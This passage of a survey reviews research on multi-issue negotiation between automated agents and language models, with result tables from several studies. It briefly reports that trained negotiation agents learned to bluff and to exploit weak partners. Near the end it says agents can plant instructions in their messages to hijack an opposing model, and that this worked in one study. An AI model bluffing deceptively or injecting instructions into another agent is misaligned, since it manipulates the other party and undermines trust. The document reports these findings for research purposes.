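Nobody has made a new offer, so the counts have not changed and the same thing can happen again. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues solved this by also counting the offers that an agent accepts. Agent 2's acceptance then raises its count to match the others', and agents 1 and 3 can move on. This makes sense under SAOP because accepting an offer shows as much willingness to settle for it as proposing it does.

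The experiments tested this version, Min with acceptances counted, on ten problems from the 2015 competition against the winners from 2015, 2017 and 2018. Three agents negotiated in each session. The sessions covered every combination of the four strategies, including repeats of the same strategy, and each agent took a turn in every role.

| Strategy | Average value (out of 100) | Standard error | Average value when a deal is made | Sessions with a deal |
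|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 81.4 | 0.35 | 87.5 | 92.6% |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 80.5 | 0.32 | 81.7 | 98.3% |
| PonPoko (2017) | 79.6 | 0.40 | 88.1 | 89.6% |
| Atlas3 (2015) | 75.8 | 0.31 | 76.5 | 99.0% |

MiCRO came first, but its lead over AgreeableAgent2018 is small compared with the standard errors, so it may not be statistically significant. MiCRO still did at least about as well as agents that model their opponents, as it had in two-agent negotiations.

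If each of three owners could choose any of the four strategies, there would be two equilibria, one in which all three use MiCRO and one in which all three use PonPoko. Every owner does better in the MiCRO equilibrium, getting 83.7 instead of 74.6. The PonPoko equilibrium is fragile, because an owner who switched to MiCRO would lose only 0.25 points, less than the standard errors in the table. But against one MiCRO agent and one PonPoko agent, MiCRO scored 63.1, the lowest of the four strategies.

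### Matching the smallest concession

*Multiagent Negotiation on Multiple Issues with Incomplete Information* (Zheng, Dai and colleagues, 2013) also ties the pace of concessions to the slowest agent, but it measures concessions by value. Its method is for issues that can vary continuously. The agents know nothing about each other's preferences and make offers in a fixed order.

On its turn, an agent accepts the current offer if it is good enough. If not, it works out how much better each opponent's latest offer is for it than that opponent's previous one. If agent 2's offer has improved by 0.05 and agent 3's by 0.02, it lowers its target by 0.02. It then takes a weighted average of everyone's latest offers and proposes the nearest outcome that is worth exactly its target. This resembles the trade-off moves that Faratin and colleagues designed for two agents, except that the agent aims at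 a compromise between all the offers.

Zheng and colleagues prove that offers made in this way always converge to an agreement if each agent's target falls to its disagreement value over time, there is some room for agreement, and values are concave. Concave values mean that a compromise between two outcomes is worth at least as much as the corresponding average of the two outcomes' values. If the targets reach the disagreement values in finite time, the agents also agree in finite time.

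In simulations with two to nine agents, negotiations took 72 to 97 rounds on average, and the agents' joint value was 88% to 93% of the joint value at the Nash solution. In these simulations, agents lowered their targets over time regardless of other agents' concessions.

Zheng and colleagues claim that a rational agent has no reason to depart from the responsive strategy. If it stops conceding, the others notice within a finite number of rounds and stop too, so it risks getting no deal. In one simulation with five agents, the talks failed this way although an agreement was possible. This risk is a good reason not to stop completely, but a less convincing reason not to concede a little more slowly, since the others would slow down too and the talks might still succeed.

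The responsive rule also brings back the problem of what counts as a concession. If agent 3 makes an offer that is better for agent 2 but not for agent 1, agent 1 sees no concession and does not concede in return. MiCRO would count the new offer as a concession, but it would also count one that helped nobody.

The method also does not suit indivisible items with complements. In the four-item example, averaging "agent 1 gets everything" and "agent 2 gets everything" would give each of them half of every item, which is impossible because the items cannot be divided.

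### Searching while negotiating

When there are too many outcomes to list, agents cannot rank them all before negotiating. In NB3, a family of algorithms that Dave de Jonge and Carles Sierra published in 2015, each agent instead searches for good proposals while it negotiates. NB3 is for several agents with limited time and non-additive values, and it needs no mediator.

The agent searches for deals using branch and bound. It builds a tree of partial deals, in which each branch adds another commitment, and estimates how good the deals on each branch could still be. It explores the most promising branches first and can drop those that cannot lead to a useful proposal. It can propose the best deals found so far while it keeps searching for better ones. It chooses proposals using two targets, one for its own value and one for the value it is prepared to leave to the others.

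De Jonge and Sierra tested NB3 on travelling salesmen who can exchange cities to shorten their routes. A city adds little distance if the salesman is passing nearby anyway, so the added distance depends on the whole bundle. The agents shortened their routes significantly, but a search with limited time cannot guarantee a Pareto-optimal deal. An agent also needs a way to estimate what a deal is worth to the others, which is harder when it knows nothing about their preferences.

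The protocol, as Festen describes it, has almost no structure. Any agent can make or withdraw an offer at any time, and an offer becomes the agreement when all the agents have proposed it. This is close to how people negotiate, but it is difficult for software. An agent has to decide when to speak and when to wait, and it cannot tell whether a silent agent is thinking or has left.

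## How do agents that learn, including language models, negotiate over bundles?

The agents described so far follow strategies that researchers wrote by hand. An agent can also learn to negotiate by imitating people or by practising against other agents. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text, can negotiate in ordinary conversation without training specifically for it.

In the experiments below, researchers give each agent a private table of values and keep a copy of both tables, so they can compare the agents' deal with the deals that were possible.

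### Dividing books, hats and balls

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced a game that later studies have reused. Two players divide five to seven items of three types (books, hats and balls). Each player has private, additive values that make the whole pool worth 10 to it. Every type is worth something to at least one player, and at least one type is worth something to both, so they cannot both get 10. They chat freely, and then each separately records the split it thinks they agreed on. If the records differ, or if they end the talks without a deal, both get 0.

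The pool can be split in at most 36 ways. If both players honestly stated their three values, they could reach the highest total by giving each type of item to whoever values it more. The game therefore mainly tests whether each player finds out what the other wants and uses that information.

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues between people and trained a neural network to continue such dialogues word by word, given one player's values. This imitation agent wrote fluent English but compromised too easily. They improved it in two ways:

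- Self-play. The agent held 4,086 practice conversations with a fixed copy of itself, and the training made its words more likely if they had led to a high score. When both copies learned, their language drifted away from English.
- Planning. Before each message, the agent drafted 10 candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the best expected score.

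In this table, the last column is the product of the two before it:

| Agent | Partner | Dialogues with a deal | Deals that were Pareto-optimal | Dialogues that ended in a Pareto-optimal deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | imitation agent | 88% | 50% | 44% |
| Self-play | imitation agent | 90% | 59% | 53% |
| Planning | imitation agent | 93% | 64% | 59% |
| Self-play and planning | imitation agent | 94% | 75% | 71% |
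| Imitation | people | 77% | 66% | 51% |
| Self-play | people | 67% | 69% | 47% |
| Planning | people | 72% | 78% | 56% |
| Self-play and planning | people | 57% | 82% | 47% |
| People | people | 80% | 77% | 62% |

Both methods helped on every measure against the imitation agent. Against people, the agent that combined them made the best deals but the fewest, so it reached a Pareto-optimal deal less often than plain imitation did. The combined agent tended to rephrase the same demand at every turn. The imitation agent gave in, but many people preferred to walk away with nothing.

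The training also taught agents to exploit a weak partner. Against the imitation agent, the strongest agent averaged 8.3 points and its partner averaged 4.2. Against people, it averaged 4.6 and they averaged 4.2.

Nobody programmed the agents to bluff, but they learned to. In one dialogue, the values were:

| Items | Value of each to the agent | Value of each to the person |
|---|---|---|
| 4 books | 0 | 1 |
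| 2 hats | 5 | 2 |
| 1 ball | 0 | 2 |

The agent first asked for the books and the hats, though the books were worth nothing to it. When the person refused, it conceded the books and kept only the hats. The agent got 10 and the person got 6, which is the highest possible total. If the person had accepted the first offer, the agent would still have got 10, but the person would have got only 2. This kind of bluff wastes value if the other side believes it, but not if the bluffer later drops it.

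### Practising without human examples

Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the conversation with offers alone, at most 10 in total. There are few ways to split the items, but a player's situation also depends on its own values and on every offer so far. Li and colleagues estimate that the player who moves first can face about 13 trillion situations, far too many to work out a strategy for each one.

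Their agents learned without any human examples, through a method called policy space response oracles (PSRO):

1. Start with one simple strategy for each player.
2. Estimate by simulation how all combinations of the strategies found so far perform.
3. Choose a mixture of these strategies, such as an equilibrium.
4. Train a new strategy that does as well as possible against this mixture, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

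In step 4, the agent plans by simulating how the negotiation could continue. The other player's values are private, so a second neural network estimates them from the agent's observations.

The rule chosen in step 3 affects efficiency. Li, Lanctot and colleagues tested several rules on Colored Trails, a game in which players trade coloured chips to cross a board. The agents came closest to the Pareto frontier when the rule was to maximize the product of the players' gains, as in Nash's solution.

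In the item game, 129 people played 547 games against five selected agents with different styles. In another 483 games, people played each other.

| Who played | People's average score | Agent's average score | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People against people | 6.93 | | 6.93 |
| Fairest agent | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 |
| Most cooperative agent | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 |
| Agent trained only by playing itself | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 |
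| Second competitive agent | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 |
| First competitive agent | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 |

Only the fairest agent produced about as much total value with people as people did with each other. While planning, it looked for a high product of the two players' scores instead of a high score for itself. The two competitive agents earned the most for themselves in matches between agents, but against people they earned less than the cooperative agent. As in the 2017 experiments, tough bargaining that worked against other programs did not work against people.

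### Private outside offers and limited signals

*Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2025) extends the item game into one called Bargain. Each player has an outside offer, a private bundle of items that it receives if the talks fail. The players make alternating offers for up to five rounds, and each round of delay reduces the value by 1%.

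With any proposal, a player may also reveal a signal showing whether its outside offer is worth more than 5 to it. It can withhold the signal but cannot falsify it. This rules out the simplest lie, inventing a good outside offer, but keeps the offer's exact value private.

Sometimes both players' outside offers are so good that no split would make both players better off. Walking away immediately is then efficient, so a high agreement rate in this game is not always a good sign.

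Konicki and colleagues trained agents with a version of PSRO that represents the game as a simplified tree of moves. They measured regret, the amount a player could gain by switching to its best strategy while the other player kept its own. Regret fell to nearly zero, and it fell faster when the method trained new strategies against equilibria that contain no empty threats, such as a threat to refuse an offer that the player would accept.

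In a second paper, *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) tried perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the stricter, belief-based concept that Mohammad used for WAR. In Bargain, it did no better than an ordinary equilibrium, and both led to nearly zero regret. This is probably because the outside-offer signals are the main hidden facts in the simplified tree, and they stop being hidden once the players reveal them.

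Agents can have low regret and still fail to reach efficient deals. Suppose the first player demands every item and will walk away on its next turn, and the second player walks away from any offer. Neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, so both have zero regret, yet they never make a deal. Excluding empty threats removes this equilibrium, because the second player would then have to accept a generous offer. But players who are unsure of each other's values can still hold out too long, even in the stricter kinds of equilibrium. The Bargain experiments show that agents can learn to play such a game without leaving much for an opponent to exploit, but the results do not include how much value the players miss.

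### Language models against each other

*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a 2025 workshop paper by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, tested nine language model variants, a trained agent and simple rule-based agents on dividing items with private values. It treated the choice of agent as a game in which each owner picks one to negotiate for them. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o gave the best combination of total value and fairness and were the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models of the time. More strategic guidance in the instructions reduced the models' most obvious mistakes.

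In the largest experiment, a competition, 253 people wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, report about 120,000 negotiations over a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair. The lease and the job offer involved several issues, so agents could gain by conceding on one issue in return for a better deal on another.

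Agents whose instructions emphasized warmth reached more deals, and therefore created more value with their partners. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, warmth had no significant effect on the total value, and warm agents earned fewer points. Agents with more dominant instructions claimed more for themselves. Neither kind of instruction affected how well the agents traded off the issues.

In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked directly at the quality of the terms. Agents from two unnamed model families held 160 negotiations over five issues with five possible levels each, giving 3,125 complete packages. Two issues mattered more to one side than to the other, one was a pure conflict, one mattered little to either side, and on the remaining one both sides wanted the same level. Each side needed at least 30% of its highest possible score.

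The agents agreed in 96.2% of the negotiations, after about six turns on average. Of the 154 deals, one was Pareto-optimal. Li, Chen and colleagues compared the deals with packages drawn at random from those that both sides would accept:

| | Agents' deals | Random acceptable packages |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto-optimal | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Share of the highest total value lost | 20.5% | 24.1% |
| Best level chosen on the issue where both sides agreed | 23.4% | 24.8% |

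The agents lost slightly less value than random choice would have, and the differences on the other two measures were not statistically significant. Pareto optimality is hard to reach with 3,125 possible packages, since setting a single issue at the wrong level can keep a deal from being optimal. In the item game, which has at most 36 splits, even the imitation agent's deals were Pareto-optimal half the time. The agents' loss of a fifth of the total value is easier to interpret than their rate of Pareto-optimal deals.

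The clearest failure was on the issue where both sides wanted the same thing, because neither had to give anything up to settle it well. Thompson and Hastie found the same mistake in people. Li, Chen and colleagues' agents stopped as soon as one of them accepted a package, and many packages were acceptable. They could have treated the accepted package as the new disagreement outcome and kept looking for one that both preferred, without risk to either side.

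Two other studies from 2026 tested stronger models. In *From Chats to Markets*, agents negotiated contracts between buyers and sellers in 160 tasks. The study divides each side's value by the highest possible total, so a deal is efficient if the two shares add up to 1. The shares added up to within 0.05 of 1 in 21.2% of cases for Anthropic's Claude and 14.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

A second count also required the product of the two shares to be at least 0.20, which on the line means each side gets at least 28% of the total. Claude met both conditions in 8.5% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 8.1%. Claude reached efficient deals more often than GPT-5.4, but more than half of Claude's efficient deals were too lopsided to meet the second condition.

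*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers supply-chain contracts under private information and breaks down the efficiency the agents lost, in percentage points:

| Source of loss | All models | Flagship models |
|---|---|---|
| Failed negotiations | 1.11 | 0 |
| Economically irrational agreements | 0.56 | 0 |
| Terms that were not the best available | 2.89 | 1.11 |
| Total | 4.56 | 1.11 |

The most capable models always reached a deal, never agreed to an irrational one, and lost about a quarter as much value as the average. All of their remaining loss came from the terms of the deals.

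Losses of 1.11 points and 20.5% conflict less than they appear to, because efficiency percentages depend on the task. If most of a contract's value comes from trading at all, mediocre terms still score well. In Li, Chen and colleagues' scenarios, a random acceptable package secures 76% of the highest total, and in other tasks the figure could be much higher. Comparing agents' deals with random acceptable ones would show how much of a high score is due to the agents, but few studies do this. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since these tests, so the results may understate what the newest agents achieve.

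### What conversation adds to bare offers

Agents can learn about each other's preferences from offers alone. In the trading game of *Choose Your Agent* (2026), players swap coloured chips that each values privately, and every proposal, acceptance and refusal reveals something about that player's values. In conversation, agents can also state their priorities, ask about the other side's, give reasons and bluff.

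The two experiments with the item game allow a rough comparison of people negotiating with and without chat. With chat, 80% of pairs recorded the same deal and players averaged 6.0 points. With bare offers, all but one of 483 games ended in a deal and players averaged 6.93. If the first average counts failed dialogues as 0, deals were worth about 7.5 points per player with chat and 6.9 without. Chat may therefore have improved the deals while making failure more common.

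However, the players who made offers without chatting earned money for every point, while those who chatted received mostly a flat fee. Two players who chatted could also lose a deal if they recorded it differently. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem for a buyer and a seller by keeping binding offers separate from messages.

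Li, Chen and colleagues told language models in some negotiations to describe their priorities truthfully and allowed them to misrepresent their priorities in others. Pairs told to be truthful lost 19.5% of the total value and pairs allowed to lie lost 21.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Deception therefore cannot explain most of the loss.

One explanation is that the agents learned little from what their partners told them. After each negotiation, Li, Chen and colleagues asked a model to take one agent's point of view and name the partner's most important issue. It was right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess. Its estimates of the least the partner would accept were off by an average of 23 points out of 100. It did no better from a participant's point of view than from that of an outsider with the same transcript.

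The model's guesses also depended on the outsider's own interests, even when the transcript stayed the same. It correctly named the partner's top priority 67% of the time when the outsider's values matched the partner's, but only 52% when they were inverted. The model was filling gaps in the evidence with the values of whoever it represented. This matters for efficiency because an agent that assumes the other side shares its priorities will overlook trades that depend on the two sides having different ones.

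Knowing the other side's preferences may not be enough either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, language models received information about their partner's preferences before bargaining over several attributes. Their reasoning described these preferences accurately from early on, but the informed side did not reliably get better results. Li, Chen and colleagues split their negotiations into two halves by how accurately the model had described the partners. The more accurate half lost 20.0% of the total value, nearly as much as the other half, which lost 21.3%.

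Conversation also creates a risk of prompt injection, in which an agent puts instructions in its messages, hoping the other model will obey them. Vaccaro and colleagues found that this tactic could be effective. An agent that can only propose an allocation can't use it.

### What more capable models can change

In the experiments above, neither the number of outcomes nor the amount of communication prevented efficient deals. Li, Chen and colleagues' agents could each have shared a short table of points and checked all 3,125 packages with a few lines of code. More capable models should do this better, and the results suggest that flagship models waste less. For larger problems, a model can use the same search programs as any other agent, but the search remains NP-hard.

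Language can reduce communication when preferences have a structure that is easy to describe. In the four-item example, agent 2 could say that w and x are worth much more to it together than apart, and agent 1 would see the full swap at once. If preferences have no such structure, intelligence doesn't help, because the lower bounds on communication already assume unlimited computing power.

Learned agents have hardly been tested on the complements that make bundles hard to negotiate over. The item game, Bargain, and the scenarios from Li, Chen and colleagues all use additive values, which rule out complements.

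Incentives also limit what negotiators can achieve, and better reasoning does not remove this limit, because the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem applies to free conversation too. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) accounts for this by setting two standards for AI negotiators. The first is the set of best contracts, found by maximizing one side's value while guaranteeing the other a given level. The paper treats this as an upper bound that only fully honest negotiators could reach. The second standard describes negotiators that disclose nothing and lower their demands over time.

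Language models may do better than the theorem suggests if they are more honest than their owners' interests require. But each owner would then have a reason to switch to a harder bargainer. Training for a higher score made the 2017 agents harder bargainers, which got them better deals with a compliant partner but fewer deals with people who could walk away.
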